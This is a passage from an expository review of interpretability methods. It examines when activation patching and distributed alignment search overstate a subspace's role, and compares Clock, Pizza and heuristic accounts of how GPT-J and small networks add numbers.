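Subtracting a complete group of tiles comes close to subtracting only the curve, h − C·B(a), because it leaves other features in the same dimensions untouched. It also leaves whatever the autoencoder did not reconstruct, which was up to 15 percent of the variance in the autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues analysed. If the model gets the number from that remainder, ablating the group will understate how much the curve matters. If addition fails, it depended on the information in those tiles, but not necessarily on their order around a circle.

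## When a patched or learned subspace overstates its role

A patch can produce the answer the experimenter predicted by a route that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. Patching can therefore mislead, even though it seems safer than ablation because the experimenter can predict a particular new answer. The risk is greatest when a training method such as DAS searches for the subspace that changes the answer most reliably.

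### A direction with two useless halves

Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the source state and the base state. Patching along a unit vector u adds (uᵀΔ)u to the base state. The patch can change the output only if the two states differ along u and later layers respond to changes along u.

Makelov and colleagues show that u can get these two properties from unrelated parts. Let n be a direction along which the states differ but which no later weight reads. Let r be a direction that later weights do read but along which the states never differ. Patching either one alone does nothing. Now suppose n and r are perpendicular, and patch along an equal mixture of them:

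u = (n + r)/√2

Because rᵀΔ is zero, uᵀΔ equals nᵀΔ/√2, and the patch adds

(uᵀΔ)u = ½(nᵀΔ)(n + r)

Only the r part of this change affects later layers, so the patch turns a difference that had no effect on the model into a change that affects it. Makelov and colleagues call r *dormant* and describe the result as an interpretability illusion.

The paper's smallest example is a network with three hidden units. It turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, so the output always equals x. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output, the second could affect the output but is always zero, and the third passes x to the output. The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

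| Patched part | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the mixture works as well as patching the third unit, although fully patching both of the first two units has no effect. Ablation is misleading in the same way. Zero-ablating the mixed direction leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which makes the output 0, as it would for any other input. But deleting the first two units entirely would leave the output at 1.

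### The indirect-object experiment

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model is given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers read this signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads and contributes almost nothing.

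They used DAS to find one direction for the name's position in that MLP's hidden neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured what percentage of the logit difference between the two names the patch removed. At 100 percent, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name tends to have the higher logit.

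To test for a dormant pathway, Makelov and colleagues split each direction into a part that later weights use and a part that those weights map to zero, then patched along each part separately. The split is exact for the MLP, whose output weights turn 3,072 neurons into 768 dimensions and so map at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state to zero. In the residual stream, later layers together use every direction, so the researchers counted a direction as used only if it reached the three main heads that copy the name.

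| Patched part | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its read part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its unread part | 0% | 0% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its read part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its unread part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole residual-stream state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the MLP direction removes nearly half of the logit difference, but patching the whole layer increases it by 8 percent. The MLP direction also loses most of its effect when the part that the model does not read is removed. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect under the same test, which suggests that the later heads read the position from it.

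Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not depend on anything the layer learned. They expect such directions in most MLP layers between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and one that reads it. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, which is also where Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the helix.

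### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that reasonable explanations can also fail the split test. They apply the test to the third unit of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the correct direction. The output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), so the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a read part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an unread part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching the full direction from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 5, but patching only the read part gives 1.8. The correct direction loses 80 percent of its effect, so it looks like an illusion under this test.

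That figure depends on leaving the read part at its reduced length of about 0.45. If we rescale it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do, the patch gives 5 and the third unit passes. But the mixed direction then passes too, because its read part also lies along (0, 2, 1), and patching along that line copies the source's entire output. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40 percent of its effect and the third unit only 20 percent. Neither version of the test singles out the third unit in this network. Makelov and colleagues describe the distinction as artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden units can swap the two directions' roles.

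More generally, the directions along which a network's states vary can have components that don't affect later computation. In the small network, every state lies on the line through (1, 0, 1), but only part of that direction affects the output. A faithful representation can therefore have a large component that doesn't affect the output, so failing the split test does not prove that a subspace is an illusion.

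Wu and colleagues also argue that the choice of metric and training data produced the apparent illusions. The MLP direction changed only 4.2 percent of answers, although GPT-2 solves the task 91.6 percent of the time. They take this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and contrast it with the roughly 85 percent they had reached in Alpaca. The logit difference can also fall by half with no visible change in behaviour. For example, a drop in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 gives a score of about 50 percent.

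Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is harder to answer, because Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and many directions could do that without representing anything about the fact. The objection does not apply to the indirect-object experiment, where the test sentences used new names, places and templates.

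The two groups agree that the layer-8 MLP is a poor place to look for the name's position, but they disagree about what to call a direction there that still shifts the output. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported example as evidence of hidden causal structure in the network rather than an illusion. Comparing the learned direction with the whole layer avoids much of this dispute, because it does not require deciding which part of a direction is real. Copying the whole layer transfers everything that differs between the two inputs, but it does not reproduce the learned direction's effect.

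### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part of a state can have more effect than all of it. Let w be the gradient of the output score, which measures how much the score rises for a small change in each entry of the state. To first order, meaning that we treat the later layers as linear, adding δ to the state changes the score by wᵀδ. If we split Δ into perpendicular parts Δ₁ and Δ₂, then

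wᵀΔ = wᵀΔ₁ + wᵀΔ₂

The effects of the two parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other part's effect is negative.

Suppose the source and base states differ by (5, 0). The table splits this difference along two perpendicular directions and gives the effects for two gradients.

| Patch | Change to the state | Effect if w = (1, 1) | Effect if w = (0, 1) |
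|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| Along (0.8, 0.6) | (3.2, 2.4) | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Along (0.6, −0.8) | (1.8, −2.4) | −0.6 | −2.4 |

With the first gradient, patching along (0.8, 0.6) changes the output by 0.6 more than patching the whole state does, because it moves the second coordinate by 2.4 even though the two inputs do not differ there. Patching along the other direction moves that coordinate back by the same amount. The larger effect therefore does not show that (0.8, 0.6) isolates the variable better. With the second gradient, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along (0.8, 0.6) still moves the output through the dormant pathway.

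The largest possible effect depends on the angle θ between Δ and w. For a single pair of inputs with θ below 90 degrees, the best direction lies halfway between the two, and its effect is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. That is 1.21 times for an angle of 45 degrees. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output layer, for which the formula gives 3.3.

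### Changing only the training objective

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the patch makes the source's answer more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this with a squared error that penalises any departure from the true effect, above or below. Both versions learned a single direction from the same random starting points. The experiments covered 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

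They first patched the last state before the output layer. Everything that affects the next token passes through this state, so copying all of it has the same effect as replacing the input. With cross-entropy, the learned direction's effect exceeded this total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total. With squared error, the learned direction's effect differed from the total by a median of 3.0 percent.

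A single position in one layer normally carries only part of the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched 18,221 such sites in six small models. At 16,489 of them, patching the subspace learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) with a cross-entropy loss had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state. Training with squared error did not help when the target was the total effect, but it removed most of the excess when the target was the effect of copying the whole state at the same site.

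Much of the excess came from changes in attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches with later attention weights fixed at their values from the base run. This removed 58 percent of the summed excess but kept 90 percent of the summed effect of copying whole states. A learned direction can make a later token attend to the patched position much more strongly than it would on either original input.

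The same comparison changes how to interpret published rankings. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, the median published score for DAS is two to three times the score for copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's measurements in six models and found that almost all of this lead came from effects larger than those produced by copying the whole state in the same places.

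### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect beside the effect of the whole state:

1. Copy the whole state at the same site and measure the effect, with a confidence interval. Inside the network, also try the site together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and use the larger contribution.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as stronger evidence.
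3. If the reference is not clearly above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention frozen. The check takes at most five patched runs for each pair of inputs. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B reading "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and judging the film. It gives each effect as a multiple of the total effect of changing the review.

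| Patched state | Whole state | DAS | DAS, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Last state before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Patching the learned direction at "sweet" has no more effect than patching the whole state, but at "cherished" it has more than eight times as much effect, nearly all of it through attention. The DAS scores alone would make "cherished" look like the more important word.

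The check measures the size of an effect, which doesn't show whether a direction is the right one. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 would fail because its effect is larger than that of the whole state (140.7 percent versus 123.6 percent), although Makelov and colleagues had good independent evidence for it. In their three-unit network, the mixed direction would pass because its effect is exactly the same as that of the whole state.

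Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to GPT-J's states, not its answers, so its effect is less likely to be inflated in this way than that of a DAS direction. The helix also had a smaller effect on addition than the real state did. Juan and colleagues, by contrast, trained the Gemma subspace to produce the donor's answer, so its success rates are best compared with those for copying the whole state at the same token.

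### States that the model never produces

Even a modest patch can put the model in a state that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for states that fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of the state (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and lies outside the disc. The same can happen with every shape except a box aligned with the patched axes. They also measured a shift away from natural states in three common methods: adding a difference between averages, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and a variant of DAS.

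Leaving the natural range is harmless if later layers ignore the change. It matters when it switches on a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues construct an example with three units that output zero unless their input is positive. A positive total means class A. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, and it is silent for every natural state of either class:

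| Class | Natural states |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers A. But only the third unit is active, with a value of 0.5. The network has reached the expected answer by a computation it never uses for a real member of class A.

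The moves along the helix and the character-count intervention add differences of the same kind, so they carry the same risk. The risk is greater for the mixed helix state, which takes its size from 32 and its last digit from 39, because no whole number has that combination of positions. An answer of 49 or 59 from GPT-J would support one of the two readings only if the later layers were working as usual.

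One remedy is to keep patched states close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states that have the intended values. In a seven-billion-parameter model, a small penalty made patched states diverge less from natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. They warn that the penalty reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

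Distance from natural states is also an unreliable sign that a patch overstates a subspace's role. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed which patches had relied on them. One task was to continue a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When DAS trained on a model whose planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes on this task relied mainly on the pathway.

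On the same task, two common measures of distance from natural states did worse than guessing at identifying the successes that needed a planted pathway. They scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where guessing would score 0.5. The patched states in those successes were, if anything, closer to natural states than the patched states in genuine successes. Liu and Chen got better results with a test further downstream. They forced later neurons to stay within the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. The test scored 0.82 or higher when the pathway pushed neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

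Experiments with planted pathways show what DAS does when a shortcut exists, but not how often trained models contain one. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard patches relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. This suggests that few successes depended on hidden pathways through such neurons, but the same measurement detected at most 2.6 percent of the successes that depended on planted in-range pathways.

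### Alignment maps that learn the task

DAS can only rotate a model's state before it swaps some of the dimensions. A nonlinear map could be used to look for variables that the model does not store along straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted and a few assumptions hold, *any* algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to *any* network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.

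These two assumptions explain why the result is possible. If every state identifies its input, a sufficiently flexible map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input. If every output can be produced by some state, the map can then supply a state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to preserve information about the input and produce an output from the state it receives.

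Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, using the indirect-object task and an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, they reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a rotation, they came close to perfect interchange intervention accuracy on a model with 410 million parameters only once its training was complete.

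The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find one or that the map will work on new inputs. A map that generalises widely is therefore better evidence than one that only fits its training examples. Running the same search on a network with random weights can show how much of the accuracy the map can produce by itself, although such a network is a poor control for ablation.

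Restricting the map to rotations avoids the theorem but assumes that the model stores its variables in linear subspaces. This restriction does not prevent inflated effects, since Tanyel and Ayvaz found them with a single direction. The helix does not need a more flexible map because C places it in a linear subspace of the residual stream, even though the helix itself is curved.

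## From a representation to an algorithm

If moving numbers along the helix changed GPT-J's answers exactly as the formula predicts, we would know that the model uses the helix (claim 3), but not how it adds (claim 4). Even a clear result from the mixed state, part 32 and part 39, would show only how later layers read one number. To add, the model has to turn a point for a and a point for b into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that it uses the Clock algorithm to do this, but at least two other accounts start from the same circles.

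### Three ways to add with the same circles

On the period-10 circle, consecutive numbers are 36 degrees apart, so 3 is at 108 degrees, 4 is at 144 and 7 is at 252.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, credit its discovery in small transformers to Nanda and colleagues. With θ = 2π/10, it uses the formulas

cos θ(a + b) = cos θa · cos θb − sin θa · sin θb

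sin θ(a + b) = sin θa · cos θb + cos θa · sin θb

For a = 3 and b = 4, cos θ(a + b) is (−0.31)(−0.81) − (0.95)(0.59) = −0.31, and sin θ(a + b) is (0.95)(−0.81) + (−0.31)(0.59) = −0.95. These are the coordinates of 7. The last step gives each candidate answer c a score of cos θ(a + b − c), which is 1 for 7 and 0.81 for 6 and 8. The algorithm has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b.

The Pizza algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues discovered, averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

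m = cos(θ(a − b)/2) · (cos(θ(a + b)/2), sin(θ(a + b)/2))

For 3 and 4, m is (−0.56, 0.77), at an angle of 126 degrees, which is half of 252. The midpoint of 2 and 5 lies on the same line through the centre. So does the midpoint of 8 and 9, on the far side, because 17 also ends in 7. Each last digit has its own line, and the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which simple neurons compute easily:

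α = |m₁| − |m₂|

β = (|m₁ + m₂| − |m₁ − m₂|)/√2

Here m₁ and m₂ are the coordinates of m. For 3 and 4, (α, β) is (−0.21, −0.79), at about 255 degrees, and the nearest number on the circle is 7.

This method fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 6 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 7, although the sums differ. Zhong and colleagues found that their networks had extra circles, with twice the frequency, that could cover these cases. On the helix, the period-5 circle could cover them too. It places 1 and 6 together at 72 degrees, and the opposite direction, 252 degrees, is the position of their sum, 7, on the period-10 circle.

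The third account has no central calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite Nikankin and colleagues, who argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" carried out by specific neurons. To see how such rules could use the circles, imagine a neuron with the input

cos θ(a − 3) + cos θ(b − 4) − 1.9

This is positive only when a ends in 3 and b ends in 4, because the two cosines add up to at most 1.81 for any other pair of digits. The neuron could raise the scores of all answers ending in 7. A hundred such neurons would form a lookup table for the last digit, and other neurons could use the linear term to favour answers of about the right size.

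| Account | How a and b combine | Operation needed | Weakness with a single circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Their angles add | Multiplication | None that depends on a − b |
| Pizza | Their points average | Absolute value | Numbers on opposite sides |
| Heuristics | Many separate rules apply | Thresholds | Cases that no rule covers |

All three can also produce a circle for a + b inside the model. The Pizza algorithm ends with a vector that points towards a + b, although the vector gets shorter as the two numbers move apart on the circle. The lookup table would produce an accurate circle if its neurons wrote out the correct digit's position on one. Finding a circle for a + b is therefore not enough to identify the Clock.

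### Telling the Clock from the Pizza in small networks

Zhong and colleagues compared two small transformers trained on addition modulo 59, where sums wrap around to 0 at 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply, and the other had fixed, uniform attention. Both arranged the numbers in circles.

If a network uses only the midpoint of the vectors for a and b, making the same small change to either vector has the same effect. If it multiplies the vectors, the effects generally differ. The average cosine between the two effects was 0.99 in the network with uniform attention and 0.33 in the other. Zhong and colleagues also tested each circle alone by removing the rest. The uniform-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza algorithm predicts, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

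They then compared formulas for the scores of all possible answers. With one circle left in the uniform-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance, but the Clock formula, which was wrong for that network, still explained about 75 percent. A fairly good fit is therefore weak evidence for an algorithm unless researchers have also fitted formulas for rival algorithms.

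In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues later disputed whether either network is a Clock. They grouped neurons by the period each responds to and studied each group's inputs together. In both kinds of network, the inputs filled a disc, like the midpoints in the Pizza algorithm, and two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of their variance. Zhong and colleagues had published one of these networks as a Clock. After repeating the comparison on hundreds of networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice.

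*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network chooses the answer that best fits all the sets. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

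The two networks still respond differently to changes in a and b, so whether they use one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description includes. At the level of detail McCracken and colleagues chose, a lookup table might count as the same algorithm too. All of this evidence comes from small networks trained on a single task, and even there, only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy had circular embeddings.

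### Heads, layers and neurons in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark ablated the helix in GPT-J and also traced the calculation through the model's components. They used patching to measure each component's total effect on the answer, and they also measured its direct effect, which is the part that reaches the output without passing through any later component.

Of the model's 448 attention heads, 20 accounted for 83.9 percent of the effect of patching them all. Kantamneni and Tegmark sorted these 20 by what they write and where their effect goes:

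| Group | Heads | Layers | Attend to | Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b heads | 11 | 9–14, 16, 18 | Tokens for a and b | Helices for a and b, mainly for later MLPs |
| Mixed heads | 4 | 15–18 | Tokens for a and b, and the last token | Helices for a, b and a + b |
| a + b heads | 5 | 19, 24–26 | The last token | The a + b helix, directly to the output |

To test this sorting, they replaced each head's output with the helices for its group and blocked the direct or indirect route that its group was not supposed to use. This kept almost 80 percent of the effect of the 20 real heads. Putting every head into one of the two pure groups still kept 70 percent, so the case for a separate mixed group is not very strong.

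The MLPs mattered more than the heads. Eleven of them, in layers 14 to 27 except 15, 24 and 25, produced 95 percent of the effect of all 28. From layer 14 to layer 18, the a + b helix describes the MLPs' outputs increasingly well, and most of their effect passes through later components. From layer 19 on, the helix describes their outputs less well, and more of their effect goes straight to the output. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that layers 14 to 18 build the a + b helix and layers 19 to 27 read it.

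They then looked at individual neurons. With 4,587 neurons working, about 1 percent of the total, and the rest fixed at their averages, the model solved 80 percent of the prompts. They modelled the input to each of these neurons as

N(a, b) = Σ c_t·t + Σ c_{T,t}·cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T)

where t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, T is one of the helix's four periods, and c and d are fitted constants. Replacing the real inputs with these formulas gave roughly 75 percent of the performance. The terms for a and b were more important before layer 19, and the terms for a + b after it.

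This is good evidence that heads first bring the two numbers to the last token, the middle MLPs then combine them, and later MLPs turn the result into an answer. But it only describes what enters and leaves the middle MLPs, and the three accounts differ about what happens inside them. A neuron that receives a cosine of a plus a cosine of b would fit the Pizza or a lookup table, but it could also fit the Clock, because neurons with curved responses can multiply using the identity (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy.

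Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses the cosine formula, but write that they are "unable to isolate this computation in the model". They treat the creation of the a + b helix as the core of the Clock algorithm, and the evidence supports a Clock in that broad sense. Zhong and colleagues define the Clock more narrowly, and under their definition the Pizza algorithm remains a serious candidate, particularly since GPT-J seems to combine the numbers in its MLPs rather than in attention.

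Patching in the a + b helix has less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J or Pythia, even though the helix for a works well there. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified algorithms, perhaps because its MLPs are *gated*, meaning that each neuron multiplies two values computed from the state. They also accept that a model might use the Clock together with other methods.

### Similar circles without a shared algorithm

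Different models may have similar number circles simply because they learned from similar text. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu and colleagues replaced every number in a transformer's training text with a randomly drawn number, drawing common numbers more often. The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained, but linear classifiers could no longer read remainders from the embeddings. Whether they could read remainders also depended on the surrounding text, the other numbers nearby, the model's design and the training method.

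Learning to add does not guarantee circles either. Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on addition alone, and the models developed circles when answers took up several tokens. With single-token answers, several strategies could solve the task, and the representation varied with the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights.

A model can also have a circle suited to a calculation but use different circles to do it. Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle, where half a turn from August gives February. Feucht and colleagues found that, when asked "What is six months after August?", the model instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same circles as in ordinary addition, and then converts 14 to February.

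They used DAS to locate the calculation at the last token. Just before the MLP in layer 18, patching a subspace for the starting month had almost exactly the predicted effect. Just after that MLP, the success rate had fallen by about 80 percentage points, and patching a subspace for the answer month had begun to work instead. But probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer month until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined the inputs.

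Patching between tasks supports this account. When Feucht and colleagues patched the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Patching in the other direction, from the months question into an addition prompt, produced the predicted number in more than 60 percent of cases, counting 114 as a match for 14, and never produced a month. The patches also preserved the difference between 3 and 15, which a calculation on a 12-month circle would have lost because both correspond to March.

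Engels and colleagues patched the weekday and month circles at the input token and showed that they affect the answer. This doesn't establish that the model calculates by rotating the circle. In Llama, the circle may only identify the month, which the model then adds as a number.

### Many explanations of one small network

Patching can support several incompatible explanations at once. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check candidate explanations exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

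They found 85 parts of this network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly with everything else removed. Each part had, on average, about 536 descriptions of its units as logic gates that matched their activations. They also searched for places where the network might carry out either of two possible algorithms, and found 159 placements with perfect patching scores, including some for each algorithm.

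These counts don't mean that GPT-J has thousands of equally good explanations. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise Méloux and colleagues added, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. They also counted the same algorithm in a different part of the network as a separate explanation. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but making the network larger increased it.

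Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict or control a model. They do need one to explain how a model adds numbers. A perfect patching score shows that an algorithm fits the interventions tested, so anyone who claims that the model uses that algorithm should also report how well other candidate algorithms fit.

### A subspace that stalled near 75 percent

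An intervention that works only some of the time can reveal that a model has a second mechanism. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (*In-Context Algebra*, 2025) trained small transformers on sequences of short equations such as "kb = i", in which each letter stands for an element of a group (a set with an operation such as addition on a clock face). The letters' meanings changed from one sequence to the next, so the models had to infer them from earlier equations in the same sequence.

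Todd and colleagues proposed that the model often answers by elimination. To complete "xy =", it collects the letters that belong to the same group and rules out impossible answers. For example, if "xb = g" has already appeared and b is not y, the answer cannot be g. They trained one 16-dimensional subspace to hold the candidates and another to hold the letters the model had ruled out.

Patching the first subspace had the predicted effect in more than 99 percent of cases. Patching the second did so in only about 75 percent, and longer training did not help. Of the failures, 99.9 percent fell into two categories. In one, at least one of the two sequences ended with an identity fact, an equation containing the element that leaves others unchanged, as 0 does in addition. In the other, the patch would have turned the final question into an identity fact. Without these cases, training quickly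 produced a subspace that worked almost perfectly.

Dropping the cases that fail will improve almost any score, so a better score alone would not establish a second mechanism, but Todd and colleagues also had direct evidence of one. In the last layer, one attention head raises the scores of both letters in the question, and another lowers the score of the identity element, which leaves the correct letter. When they pushed the state along a single direction, the model chose one of the two letters 99.2 percent of the time on questions where neither was correct. When they also added a false equation that made the left-hand letter look like the identity, the model chose the other letter 96.1 percent of the time.

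A reader could have mistaken a single average of 75 percent for evidence of a mostly correct account with some noise. The neuron fits in GPT-J also recover about 75 percent of performance. Sorting the sums that the fits get wrong might show whether they are imprecise everywhere or miss a separate method that the model uses for certain sums.

### Weights, paths and predicted errors

Weights can show what a component is able to compute. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in Llama's layer-18 MLP, whose output weights point into the subspace for the sum. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent. Keeping them and removing all the other neurons in the MLP lowered it only to 86 percent.

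These neurons are gated, so each can directly multiply two readings of its input, one of which passes through the gate. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one input through the gate and the other through the second reading, as the Clock's products would require. But in ordinary addition, all 28 mix the two numbers in both readings. Feucht and colleagues offer multiplication only as a hypothesis. The next step would be to check whether the output weights combine the products into the cosine formula.

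The same neurons also show how a set of rules and a calculation with circles can coexist. One neuron responds when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and another responds when two even numbers give an even sum. Each looks like a heuristic by itself, but together the neurons for a given period write a vector that points to the correct remainder. Removing the two parity neurons shifted probability towards neighbouring answers with the wrong parity, the error expected from their role.

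Blocking paths between components can test the order of the steps. The Clock and the Pizza both require the model to bring a and b together before it represents their sum. A model that uses a collection of rules could instead send some information about a straight to the output, for example to rule out answers smaller than a. Blocking the route through the middle MLPs while leaving the direct routes open would show how much of the answer depends on such rules. This test would not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, since both could use the same route.

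Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number states with an R² of 0.997, then tested how well adding along that line worked. For sums up to 100, this method was right less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 percent. The model therefore does not rely on this line alone.

When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is 10 too low in 45.7 percent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 percent. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that the model was failing to carry. That would make answers that are 10 too low more common when the two last digits add up to 10 or more, but they found no significant difference. They now suspect the step that reads the answer from the a + b helix. That step could produce errors of 10 because numbers 10 apart have the same positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. But any algorithm that used those circles would tend to make the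 same mistakes, so these errors are not evidence for the Clock over other such algorithms.

Llama's errors on months are more informative. Most of its mistakes with durations of up to a year occur when the answer passes December. We would expect this if Llama adds first and converts afterwards, because only those questions require subtracting 12. When Llama answered a month question wrongly, patching its state into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum in 63 percent of cases. In those cases, the addition had probably worked and the conversion had failed.

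A similar test could distinguish the Clock from the Pizza in GPT-J. An experimenter would let only the period-10 circle vary at the tokens for a and b, hold the rest of the helix at its average, and check the last digit of the answer. If GPT-J uses the Pizza, it should fail when the two last digits are five apart, as in 1+6, but not when they are close, as in 3+4. Neither the Clock nor a complete lookup table should produce this pattern, so telling those two apart would still require examining the weights.
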